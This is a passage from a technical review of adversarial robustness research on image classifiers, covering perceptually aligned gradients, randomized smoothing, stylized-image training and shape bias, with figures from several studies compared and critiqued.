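Low-contrast images offer a partial test of whether adversarial training merely moves a network to lower frequencies. Reducing contrast moves every pixel value towards grey, which shrinks all the wave patterns by the same factor. Apart from overall brightness, the balance between coarse and fine patterns stays the same, so a network that had only moved to lower frequencies should classify these images about as well as before. Instead, adversarial training reduces accuracy most on these images. Gavrikov and colleagues attribute the loss to differences at the lowest frequencies, but a uniform reduction in contrast changes only the brightness there.

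The weak-feature account better explains failures on low-contrast images, because a network that has learned to ignore small differences has little left to use when every difference in the image is small. This explanation goes beyond the model of Tsipras and colleagues, in which shrinking all the features equally wouldn't change the sign of their weighted sum. Fog is a less useful test because it both lowers contrast and adds a slowly varying haze, so either explanation could account for the failures on foggy images.

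A more direct test would use cue-conflict images that combine a faint, coarse outline with a fine, high-contrast texture. Adversarial training should increase the share of texture answers on these images if the strength of a feature matters most, and the share of shape answers if its frequency matters most. Existing cue-conflict images can't distinguish between these explanations because style transfer doesn't control the contrast or frequency of the textures it produces.

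## Input gradients that resemble the object

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks' answers. The input gradient instead measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter a class score or the loss. Displayed as a picture, the gradient of an adversarially trained network often resembles the object, as Zhang and Zhu's SmoothGrad maps did. Researchers call this a perceptually aligned gradient. An outline in the gradient does not by itself prove that the network decides by shape.

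### The first gradient pictures

Tsipras and colleagues noticed the effect while studying the conflict between accuracy and robustness. They computed the gradient of the loss for networks trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes such as "dog" and "insect". They clipped extreme values and rescaled the rest for display, but did not otherwise process the gradients. The gradients of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that people notice, while those of the standard networks looked like noise.

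They also ran PGD with much larger budgets than in training. On the reduced ImageNet, they trained a network at an ℓ2 budget of 1 and then attacked it with a budget of up to 40, enough to change every pixel value by a tenth of its range. The altered images often looked like pictures of another class when the network was adversarially trained, but like noisy copies of the originals when it was a standard network.

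Some defences only seem to work because their gradients give an attacker no useful direction. Tsipras and colleagues consider this problem less likely in adversarially trained models, because following their gradients eventually leads to a picture of another class. They describe these experiments as exploratory, and the evidence consists of example pictures.

Their explanation is that people ignore small pixel changes, so a network trained to ignore them too becomes more like human vision. In their weak-feature model, the network no longer responds to thousands of faint clues, which could explain why the noise disappears. It is less clear why edges in particular remain.

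### Drawing a class by raising its score

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, turned the effect into a way of generating images. They start from a seed image $x_0$ and search nearby for the image that the network most readily assigns to a chosen class $y$:

$$x = \arg\min_{\|x' - x_0\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(x', y)$$

This is a targeted PGD attack, in which each step lowers the loss for a chosen class instead of raising the loss for the correct one. To vary the pictures, each attack starts from a random seed drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the chosen class's training images.

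The classifier was an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with only 45% accuracy on ImageNet, yet its pictures reached an Inception Score of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. This score is high when a separate classifier confidently assigns the pictures to many different classes. The pictures did much worse than BigGAN's (36.0 against 7.4) on a second measure, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower. Santurkar and colleagues explain that the pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often affect other networks too. Part of the high Inception Score may therefore come from fooling the scoring classifier.

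Some of their other experiments are more informative about shape. When they started from hand-drawn sketches of animals, raising the class score kept the main features of the sketch and added fine detail. To turn horses into zebras, they trained a classifier on only those two classes and followed its gradient, which changed features such as colour, texture and stripes. One such classifier, trained with ℓ∞ attacks, changed the background instead of the animal. They could also paint stripes, grass or sky into part of a picture by raising the activity of a single neuron. Although all of these networks were adversarially trained, their gradients still added a lot of texture and scenery.

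### The same effect under randomized smoothing

Adversarial training is not the only way to get aligned gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found them under randomized smoothing, which builds a robust classifier by averaging a network's outputs over many noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat{f}_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, \sigma^2 I)}\left[ f(x + g) \right]$$

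Here $f$ is the original network, $g$ is random noise and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. A small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds still overlap almost entirely, so the average can't change much. If the top class leads the second by a wide enough margin, one can prove, unlike with adversarial training, that no change within a certain ℓ2 distance alters the answer. In practice, the average is estimated from a finite sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

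Kaur and colleagues smoothed a ResNet-50 that had trained on noisy ImageNet photographs, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. They estimated each gradient from 20 noisy copies and ran targeted PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 40. The resulting pictures resembled the target class, as they do for adversarially trained networks. (A SmoothGrad map is in effect the gradient of a smoothed network.)

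With a noise level of $\sigma = 1$, the attack tended to produce a single object of the target class, but with $\sigma = 0.25$ it scattered features of that class across the picture. Even at the middle noise level, pictures generated from random seeds often lacked overall coherence. A "solar dish", for example, consisted of several overlapping dishes. A gradient can therefore look meaningful to people even when the recognisable parts it adds don't form one object with one outline.

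### Distance to the boundary in a linear classifier

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, use a simple calculation to link robustness to the direction of the gradient. They begin with a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the pixel values, $w \cdot x$, and chooses one class if the sum is positive and the other if it is negative. The gradient of this sum is $w$ for every image.

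To change the answer, an attacker has to push the score past zero. The most efficient change points directly along $w$ or directly against it, and a change of length $r$ in that direction moves the score by $r\|w\|$. The distance to the decision boundary is therefore

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|} = \|x\| \, |\cos \delta|$$

where $\delta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient. For a given image, this distance is largest when the gradient points in the same direction as the image or in exactly the opposite one. The gradient picture is then a copy of the image or its negative.

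A two-pixel image $x = (3, 4)$ has length 5. With $w = (3, 4)$, the score is 25 and the distance to the decision boundary is 25/5 = 5. With $w = (4, -2)$, the score is 12 − 8 = 4 and the distance is 4/√20 ≈ 0.89. Both classifiers give the same answer, but a change less than a fifth as large is enough to change the second one's answer. Doubling all the weights doesn't affect the distance because it doubles both the score and $\|w\|$.

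The link weakens when the classifier also adds a constant $b$ to the score, which makes the distance $|w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|$. With $w = (4, -2)$ and $b = 20$, the distance rises to 24/√20 ≈ 5.37, but the gradient is as badly aligned as before.

### What carries over to deep networks

Many deep networks are piecewise linear, which means that within a small region around an image, they behave like a linear classifier with a constant. For such networks, Etmann and colleagues split each class score $\Psi$ exactly into two parts:

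$$\Psi(x) = x \cdot \nabla_x \Psi(x) + \sum_k b_k \frac{\partial \Psi(x)}{\partial b_k}$$

The first part measures how well the gradient matches the image, and the second comes from the network's constants $b_k$. If the constants contribute little, a robust network must have a gradient that aligns well with the image, as in the linear case.

They tested this on versions of a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and on 16 small networks for MNIST, which they made robust by penalising large loss gradients instead of training on attacks. For each network, they attacked 1,000 images and measured the distance from each image to its nearest adversarial example. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median distance. The alignment term's share of a theoretical upper bound on the distance also rose, from below 0.55 to almost 0.85, so the more robust networks behaved more like the linear classifier.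 On MNIST, alignment rose at first, then levelled off.

For individual images, however, the relationship held only on MNIST. On ImageNet, how well the gradient matched a photograph did not visibly correlate with how hard that photograph was to attack. A clear gradient picture is therefore some evidence that the network as a whole is robust, but very little evidence that its answer on that photograph is.

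The calculation also predicts that a perfectly aligned gradient will copy the whole image, including its texture and plain areas, whereas the gradients people report look like outlines. In a row of pixels where an object 100 pixels wide has value 1 and the background has value 0, a gradient that copies the object has an alignment of 100/10 = 10. A gradient that is nonzero only at the two edges, with +1 just inside and −1 just outside, has an alignment of 2/2 = 1. The linear account thus explains why gradients might resemble the image, but not why they would look like outlines. Etmann and colleagues also warn against equating alignment with interpretability, partly because alignment depends on how the pixel values are encoded.

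### Resistance to changes that leave the set of natural images

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer a more general explanation. Almost every possible combination of pixel values looks like noise, and natural images occupy only a thin, curved surface, called a manifold, in the space of all combinations. A few ways of changing a photograph move it along this surface to other natural images, but most move it off the surface. Srinivas and colleagues propose that gradients align with perception when a network is much less sensitive to changes that leave the surface than to changes along it.

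For very small changes, this follows from the definition of a gradient. Random noise $u$ changes a score by about $\nabla f \cdot u$. If $\nabla f_{\text{off}}$ is the part of the gradient that points away from the surface, and $u_{\text{off}}$ the same part of the noise, then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[ (f(x + u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2 \right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[ (f(x + u) - f(x))^2 \right]} \approx \frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

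Suppose an image has two pixels and the surface runs along the first axis. If the gradient is (3, 4), the off-surface component makes up 16/25, or 64%, of its squared length. If the gradient is (4, 0.5), that share is under 2%, so the gradient points almost entirely along the surface and the network barely responds to changes that leave it.

The two properties are the same, so the explanation depends on why robust training would reduce sensitivity in the off-surface directions in particular, when the attack budget applies equally to all directions. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the difference comes from also training the model to classify correctly. Natural images of different classes differ along the surface, so insensitivity to those differences reduces accuracy, whereas insensitivity to changes that leave the surface does not. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof of this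 for deep networks.

To test the idea, they trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, randomized smoothing or a gradient penalty, at many strengths. They estimated the surface around each image with a separate network that compresses and reconstructs images. They then added noise along the surface or at right angles to it and measured how much the classifier's output changed. They took their stand-in for an ideal gradient from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise and so provides a direction that makes an image more typical of real ones.

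All three methods led to the same sequence, which Srinivas and colleagues divide into three kinds of robustness:

| Kind of robustness | Sensitivity to noise | Accuracy | Similarity to the diffusion model's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Higher off the surface than along it | High | Low |
| Bayes-aligned | Lower off the surface, about unchanged along it | Still good | Highest |
| Excessive | Low in both directions | Falls sharply | Falls again |

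"Bayes-aligned" refers to the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best one possible with full knowledge of how images of each class occur. On 64 × 64 ImageNet images, similarity also rose and then fell with stronger training. On full-size ImageNet, similarity rose with robustness in networks from Salman and colleagues' 2020 release.

The similarity measure compares an AlexNet's activations on the two gradient images. It matches human judgements fairly well, but standard AlexNets mostly classify images by texture on the cue-conflict test, so a high similarity score doesn't necessarily mean that the outlines match.

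Srinivas and colleagues also separate the signal, the pixels that carry information about the class, from distractors, which carry none. They prove that the gradients of a Bayes-optimal classifier involve only the signal. To test whether robust networks come closer to this, they added a letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distractor. The standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for the adversarially trained network. In varied datasets such as ImageNet, however, the background often carries information about the class too. When it does, the theory gives no reason to expect the gradient to pick out only the object.

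### Training for aligned gradients directly

If robustness produces aligned gradients, the reverse might also be true. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks on unaltered images with an extra term in the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{CE}}(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{C} \left( 1 - \cos\left( \nabla_x f_t(x),\, g(x, t) \right) \right)$$

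The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second grows as the gradient of each class score $f_t$ diverges in direction from a target gradient $g(x,t)$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term.

No list of correct gradients exists, so researchers tried several substitutes. The simplest point from the current image towards an example of class $t$ or towards the average of all training images in that class. A more elaborate substitute uses a diffusion model to estimate two directions, one that makes an image more typical of class $t$ and one that makes it more typical of images in general. Subtracting the second from the first gives an estimate of the direction that raises the probability of class $t$.

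They attacked the networks with AutoAttack, at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. For STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training images, the ℓ∞ budget was 4/255. The ViT in the table is a transformer, and the other networks are ResNet-18s. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Dataset and network | Training | Clean | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Standard | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
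| | Aligned, class average | 81.41 | 47.25 | 11.24 |
| | Aligned, diffusion model | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 |
| | Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 |
| | Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | Standard | 80.51 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| | Aligned, diffusion model | 85.75 | 61.02 | 22.10 |
| | Adversarial, ℓ2 | 72.81 | 42.99 | 8.13 |
| | Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 62.20 | 42.80 | 24.62 |
| STL | Standard | 82.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
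| | Aligned, class average | 70.66 | 58.90 | 33.71 |
| | Aligned, diffusion model | 74.79 | 65.96 | 43.53 |
| | Adversarial, ℓ2 | 54.99 | 46.04 | 23.33 |
| | Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 54.90 | 46.33 | 28.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 74.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Aligned, class average | 58.89 | 19.94 | 2.78 |
| | Aligned, diffusion model | 55.94 | 29.25 | 8.24 |
| | Adversarial, ℓ2 | 58.05 | 30.51 | 8.03 |
| | Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 52.92 | 26.31 | 14.63 |

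Training for aligned gradients made every network far more robust than standard training did. On Tiny ImageNet, the diffusion-model version reached 25.21% accuracy under the ℓ2 attack and 5.50% under the ℓ∞ attack, compared with 2.37% and 0% for the standard network. Ganz and colleagues give no adversarially trained comparison for this dataset. Increasing $\lambda$ made the gradients more recognisable and the networks more robust.

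They describe the results as comparable to adversarial training. That is fair for ℓ2 attacks, but under ℓ∞ attacks the ResNet-18s with aligned gradients did far worse than those trained on ℓ∞ attacks on both CIFAR datasets. These ResNet-18s did clearly better on STL, where adversarial training suffers from a lack of data. The transformer did better than its adversarially trained counterparts under the ℓ2 attack, but it also beat the standard transformer on unaltered images. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the diffusion model compensating for a small training set.

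At larger budgets, the comparison again depends on the norm. The CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with aligned gradients kept 30.43% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack of size 1, against 18.81% for the ℓ2-trained network and 25.26% for the ℓ∞-trained one. Under an ℓ∞ attack of 16/255, it kept only 1.92%, against 8.02% for the ℓ∞-trained network. Both adversarially trained networks were trained only on smaller attacks, and training on larger ones would probably have helped them.

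Ganz and colleagues also ran seven other attacks, and the network with aligned gradients outperformed the ℓ2-trained one on five. When the attack lowered the image's contrast, the network with aligned gradients kept 44.71% accuracy, compared with 20.02% for the ℓ2-trained network. Most studies of adversarially trained networks find that they perform poorly at low contrast. This may come from training on attacks rather than from aligned gradients.

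Adding the alignment term to adversarial training helped slightly. It raised accuracy under the ℓ2 attack from 60.82% to 61.73% when added to ℓ2 adversarial training, and accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack from 43.54% to 45.78% when added to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. The earlier *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used maps of class-relevant pixels to imitate adversarial perturbations during training, and also reported larger gains with finer maps.

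It is uncertain how much of this robustness is due to alignment. The extra term does not depend on the gradient's length, but training could still shorten the gradient as a side effect, and short gradients alone make a network harder to attack. The tests may also overestimate robustness, because the network's gradients were trained directly and most of the attacks follow gradients. One of AutoAttack's four attacks uses no gradients, which reduces this risk, but an attack designed against this defence might still lower the figures.

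Even if the robustness is genuine, it doesn't seem to depend on outlines. Gradient targets pointing towards a blurry average of thousands of training images were enough to raise CIFAR-10 accuracy under the ℓ2 attack from zero to 47.25%.

### Whether an outline-like gradient shows reliance on shape

According to *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that one can change a standard classifier's input gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. For example, suppose someone multiplies each pixel value of the input by the matching pixel of a drawing of a boat, sums the results, and adds this total to all 1,000 class scores. This adds the boat to the gradient of every score, but the probabilities stay the same for every image because they depend only on the differences between scores.

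*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* argues that the gradients of robust classifiers resist such manipulation because the attacks used in training depend on them. This argument doesn't rule out the boat, since those attacks follow the gradient of the loss, which the boat leaves unchanged. The trick therefore can't alter the loss gradients that Tsipras and colleagues displayed, which makes them better evidence than gradients of raw class scores.

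Even a trustworthy gradient shows only where small changes to the input affect the output, not how the network combines the pixels. A network that detects a zebra by its stripes could have a gradient concentrated on the borders between black and white, and a person would see the outline of a zebra filled with lines. Srinivas and colleagues count fur that helps to identify a cat as part of the signal, just like the cat's outline, so alignment with the signal can't distinguish reliance on shape from reliance on texture.

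Adversarially trained ResNet-50s still classify many cue-conflict images by texture, and nothing in the gradient experiments suggests that their gradients stop following edges on those images. A better test would compare gradients on cue-conflict images that a network classifies by shape with gradients on those it classifies by texture, because in ordinary photographs shape and texture belong to the same object.

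Recent work mostly applies aligned gradients. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained ImageNet networks to find image edits that would change a classifier's answer and still make sense to people. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies a harmful use, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model. More robust models generally gave the attacker gradients with more recognisable structure.

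The resemblance to natural images may not extend far beyond the gradients, though. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) examines the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, and compares the main directions of variation among these inputs with those among natural images. For standard networks, the match was no better than expected from random directions. It improved with robustness, but was only slightly better than chance even for the most robust networks.

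## Networks trained on stylized images and then attacked

Training on Stylized-ImageNet involves no adversarial examples, yet one network trained this way has a shape bias of 0.81, higher than that of any adversarially trained ResNet-50 discussed so far. If reliance on shape makes a network robust, this one should be hard to attack.

### How stylized images make texture useless

To make Stylized-ImageNet, Geirhos and colleagues gave each ImageNet photograph the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434 and kept the photograph's label. One cat might get the brushwork of a seascape and another that of a portrait, so texture no longer predicts the class, but the object's overall shape mostly survives. They made the cue-conflict images with a different style-transfer method, so a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet can't do well on the cue-conflict test just because it was trained on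 the same method's output.

To check that texture was no longer enough to classify the images, they also trained the networks limited to small patches on stylized images. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, top-five accuracy was 10.0%, compared with 70.0% on ordinary photographs. An unrestricted ResNet-50 reached 79.0% on stylized images. Patches of 33 × 33 pixels still gave 48.9%, so the stylized images keep some useful local information, perhaps small contours such as those of an eye or a beak.

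Geirhos and colleagues trained three ResNet-50s with these images, all starting from weights already trained on ImageNet:

- The first trained on stylized images only and is the one with a shape bias of 0.81. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet was 60.18%, compared with 76.13% for the standard network.
- The second trained on stylized images and photographs together and reached 74.59%. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* puts the shape bias of such a network at about 0.37.
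- The third was the second with further training on photographs. It reached 76.72%, slightly more than the standard network. Chen and colleagues found that a stylized-image network returned to a shape bias of about 0.20 after such further training.

Only the first network is a strong test of whether relying on shape protects against attack, because the other two still rely on texture in most of their shape-or-texture decisions.

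### Which robustness the 2018 paper tested

The full title of the 2018 paper ends with the claim that "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness". Robustness here means accuracy on distorted images, such as noisy, filtered or low-contrast ones, and on the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C. Geirhos and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks. They argued that noise easily distorts local texture while the object's shape stays relatively stable. This argument doesn't automatically extend to attacks, because an attacker looks for the change that does the most damage to one particular network, whereas rain or camera noise doesn't depend on the network. A network can therefore cope well with such corruptions and still fail completely against an attack.

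Even for corruptions, networks with a higher shape bias were not reliably more robust. The network trained on both kinds of images had a clearly lower error on ImageNet-C than the standard network, but the one trained only on stylized images had a slightly higher error.

### One perturbation for every image

Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models*, attacked all three stylized-image networks and a standard ResNet-50 with universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is a single pattern of pixel changes that the attacker adds to every image. The attacker looks for the pattern that raises the total loss over many images:

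$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_i L(\theta, x_i + \delta, y_i)$$

The method resembles PGD, but each gradient step uses a batch of images to update one shared pattern $\delta$. Finding a shared $\delta$ is harder for the attacker than choosing a separate one for each image. A network that fails against a universal perturbation would therefore do at least as badly against the best image-specific attack with the same budget.

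*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) had already reported patterns that changed two older networks' predicted labels for more than 90% of 50,000 validation images. These patterns also worked on images not used to compute them. Co and colleagues computed and tested their patterns on the same 50,000 images, which gives the attacker an advantage, though probably a small one.

The main attack budget was an ℓ∞ change of 10/255, two and a half times the usual 4/255. The reported fooling rate is the share of images that the network misclassifies after the change. This includes images it would misclassify anyway, so the table below also lists each network's error rate on unchanged images, calculated from its clean accuracy. All figures are percentages.

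| Network used to compute the pattern | Tested on: photographs only | Tested on: both, then photographs | Tested on: both | Tested on: stylized only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 23.9 | 23.3 | 25.4 | 39.8 |
| Photographs only | 92.5 | 81.9 | 63.3 | 48.3 |
| Both, then photographs | 85.4 | 88.2 | 66.3 | 49.3 |
| Both | 86.9 | 85.5 | 91.7 | 70.0 |
| Stylized only | 56.5 | 57.2 | 69.9 | 92.4 |

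The stylized-only network's shape bias of 0.81 gave it no protection when the attacker computed the pattern on the network under attack. It misclassified 92.4% of the images, compared with 92.5% for the standard network. The paper states that this rate is above 90% for every network, but it reports 88.2% for the third stylized-image network.

The pattern computed on the standard network raised the stylized-only network's error from 39.8% to only 48.3%, whereas the pattern computed on the stylized-only network raised the standard network's error from 23.9% to 56.5%. Co and colleagues conclude that stylized training moves the weakness to a different set of features rather than removing it. In support of this, the network with further training on photographs responded to all the patterns almost as the standard network did, as one would expect if it had gone back to using texture.

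The budget is so large that it could hide moderate differences, since three of the networks are less than 9% accurate under their own patterns. Co and colleagues also made a targeted pattern for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, meant to push every image towards that class. Most of these patterns succeeded on about 50% to 70% of the images. The network trained on both kinds of images seemed slightly more resistant than the standard and stylized-only networks.

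Because the networks have different weaknesses, Co and colleagues averaged the predictions of the standard network, the stylized-only network and the one trained on both. The combined system reached 76.02% accuracy on clean images and 20.37% under the worst pattern, where the best single network reached 8.33%. However, they computed the patterns against individual networks. They report no adaptive attack, which would use full knowledge of the defence to compute a pattern against the average itself. The gain may therefore come largely from using patterns that don't fit the combined system.

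### Attacks on individual images

*Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues, 2020) includes a small test with PGD, which computes a separate change for each image. The two budgets, 3/32 and 3/16, are almost certainly in the ℓ2 norm, because an ℓ∞ budget of 3/16 would allow changes of 48 steps on the 256-level scale and leave a standard network with practically no accuracy. Both attacks are weak, since even the larger one, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel value by only about an eighth of a step.

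| ResNet-50 trained on | Accuracy at 3/32 (%) | Accuracy at 3/16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 52.1 | 34.7 |
| Stylized images | 39.6 | 25.5 |
| Both | 53.9 | 38.5 |

Utrera and colleagues emphasise the last row, where training on both kinds of images improved accuracy under attack by about two and four points. But the stylized-only network, which should have the highest shape bias, did worst, probably mostly because of its low clean accuracy. If these networks have the clean accuracies that Geirhos and colleagues reported, the stylized-only network keeps about 66% of its clean accuracy at the smaller budget and the standard one about 68%, so the two are about equally easy to attack.

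### Training on both shape and texture

Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, argue that a strong preference for either cue is a handicap. A network that ignores texture can hardly tell a lemon from an orange, and one that ignores shape may confuse a fur coat with an Egyptian cat. They therefore used style transfer between pairs of training photographs, so that the texture belongs to a real class instead of a random painting, and gave each blend a label that is a mixture of the two classes:

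$$\tilde{y} = \gamma\, y_{\text{shape}} + (1 - \gamma)\, y_{\text{texture}}$$

They used $\gamma = 0.8$, so a picture with the shape of a chimpanzee and the texture of a lemon counts as 80% chimpanzee and 20% lemon. With $\gamma = 1$ the network trains on shape labels only, and with $\gamma = 0$ it trains on texture labels only.

Li and colleagues trained the networks on both ordinary photographs and these blends. ResNets rescale the values in each channel using statistics gathered during training. The researchers kept separate statistics for the photographs and the blends, and used only those for photographs in testing. This helps protect clean accuracy, which rose from 76.4% to 76.9% for ResNet-50.

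Their only adversarial test was FGSM, a single-step attack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. Accuracy under this attack rose from 17.1% to 27.4% for ResNet-50, from 23.1% to 34.4% for ResNet-101 and from 25.2% to 39.6% for ResNet-152. The network that Geirhos and colleagues had trained only on stylized images was just 5.6% accurate under the attack.

FGSM makes poor use of a budget as large as 16/255. The gradient at the original image describes the loss accurately only for small changes, so a single large step may land where the loss is no longer high. An attack that takes many small steps can correct its direction along the way. Zhang and Zhu's FGSM-trained network showed that a good result against a single-step attack is very weak evidence of resistance to stronger ones.

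It is also unclear how much of the gain is related to shape. Li and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 trained with CutMix and MoEx, two methods that blend pairs of images without separating shape from texture, kept 41.0% accuracy under the same attack. But on stylized images it was less accurate than the standard network (5.0% against 7.4%). A network can therefore improve more than it would with debiased training without showing any sign of better shape recognition.

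### Forty-eight networks under the same attack

Gavrikov and Keuper put all of these training methods, and many others, through one PGD test. They kept the architecture the same for all 48 ResNet-50s because it can affect both robustness and the preference for shape. The networks fall into seven groups:

- one standard network,
- 12 trained with various kinds of image augmentation, including Li and colleagues' three ways of labelling blends,
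- the three networks trained with stylized images,
- 15 from an adversarial training series, one of them with a budget of zero,
- six that learned their features by contrastive learning, without labels,
- ten trained with newer general-purpose recipes,
- one whose convolution filters kept their random starting weights.

The attack had an ℓ∞ budget of only 0.5/255, half of one pixel intensity level, because stronger attacks would have reduced most of these networks to almost zero accuracy. It took 40 steps of size 2/255. Each step is four times the budget, so the projection always moves a changed pixel value to one end of its permitted range. The search is therefore rather coarse, and a finer one might have lowered the scores somewhat.

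The table lists 16 of the 48 networks. Asterisks mark the approximate shape biases taken from other papers and given above. The last column is PGD accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy (%) | Shape bias | PGD accuracy (%) | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.15 | 0.21 | 18.39 | 24 |
| Stylized images only | 60.18 | 0.81 | 12.33 | 20 |
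| Stylized images and photographs | 74.59 | 0.37* | 22.47 | 30 |
| Both, then photographs | 76.72 | 0.20* | 21.23 | 28 |
| Blends with texture labels | 75.27 | 0.20 | 16.83 | 22 |
| Blends with shape labels | 76.21 | 0.28 | 25.18 | 33 |
| Blends with mixed labels (debiased) | 76.89 | 0.26 | 25.99 | 34 |
| Newer PyTorch recipe | 80.34 | 0.17 | 39.90 | 50 |
| Random noise added to images | 67.22 | 0.51 | 48.27 | 72 |
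| NoisyMix (augmentation with noise) | 77.05 | 0.32 | 50.70 | 66 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 0.05 | 75.58 | 0.24 | 46.86 | 62 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 0.5 | 73.17 | 0.41 | 64.30 | 88 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 5 | 56.14 | 0.69 | 53.63 | 96 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 72.04 | 0.45 | 66.39 | 92 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 69.09 | 0.54 | 65.25 | 94 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 54.53 | 0.72 | 52.57 | 96 |

The network trained only on stylized images has the highest shape bias of all 48 networks and the lowest PGD accuracy. Its PGD accuracy is low partly because its clean accuracy is low, but it also keeps a slightly smaller share of that accuracy under attack than the standard network does. The network trained with the newer PyTorch recipe has more than twice the standard network's PGD accuracy, despite a lower shape bias (0.17 against 0.21). Among the networks without adversarial training, Gavrikov and Keuper found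 no significant correlation between shape bias and PGD accuracy.

Debiased training raises PGD accuracy from 18.39% to 25.99%, a real but small gain against such a weak attack. An attacker allowed changes of up to 16/255 could also use the smaller changes that this PGD attack found, so the network's accuracy under the best possible attack at 16/255 can't exceed about 26%. It is probably close to zero, although FGSM left it at 27.4%.

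The eleven networks with the highest PGD accuracy are all adversarially trained, and NoisyMix ranks next. Among the adversarially trained networks, robustness rises with shape bias up to about 0.5 and then falls. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that a balance of shape and texture may work best, though they warn that the correlation could be spurious because only adversarially trained networks reach the highest accuracies.

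The strength of the test attack could explain the peak more simply. The attack lowers the accuracy of the network trained at 8/255 by only about two points, from 54.53% to 52.57%. That network scores lower under attack than the one trained at 1/255 because its clean accuracy is much lower. The share of clean accuracy that the networks keep under attack continues to rise with training budget and shape bias, well past a shape bias of 0.5. Against a stronger attack, the networks trained with small budgets would lose far more accuracy, and the best result would probably come from a network with a larger training budget and a higher shape bias. The peak at 0.5 therefore probably reflects the choice of test budget and shouldn't serve as a target for training.

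### What the correlation can and can't show

Gavrikov and Keuper call the adversarially trained networks "extremely homogenous" because their training differed almost only in the attacks used. They conclude that this collection of networks can neither prove nor rule out a causal link.

A larger training budget makes a network more resistant to attack, but it also raises shape bias, lowers clean accuracy and improves performance on images without fine detail. Among adversarially trained networks, each of these properties will therefore correlate with robustness, whether or not it contributes to it. These networks also do badly on low-contrast images, but that doesn't suggest that failing on such images protects them from attack.

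It is more informative to compare networks that have similar shape biases but were trained differently. Among the networks in the study with a shape bias of about 0.5, PGD accuracy is 65.25% for the one adversarially trained at 2/255, 48.27% for the one trained on random noise, and 40.40% for the one trained on heavily distorted images (DeepAugment and AugMix). The robustness of these three networks differs by up to about 25 points, even though they prefer shape to about the same extent.

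In the ℓ2 series, raising the training budget from 0 to 0.05 increases PGD accuracy from 18.88% to 46.86%, but shape bias only from 0.21 to 0.24. Much of the resistance to this weak attack appears before shape bias changes noticeably. Shape might still matter more against stronger attacks, which this study did not test.

Stylized training fails to protect a network against attack because it makes texture useless for predicting the label but doesn't penalise the network for reacting strongly to tiny changes. Whether the network is detecting an outline or fur, it can rely on faint, fragile features that an attacker can alter. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the paintings add a lot of fine detail to the images and that the network comes to rely on sharp edges, which would explain why it performs poorly on blurred images. This reliance could also make the network easier to attack, but they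 didn't test that.

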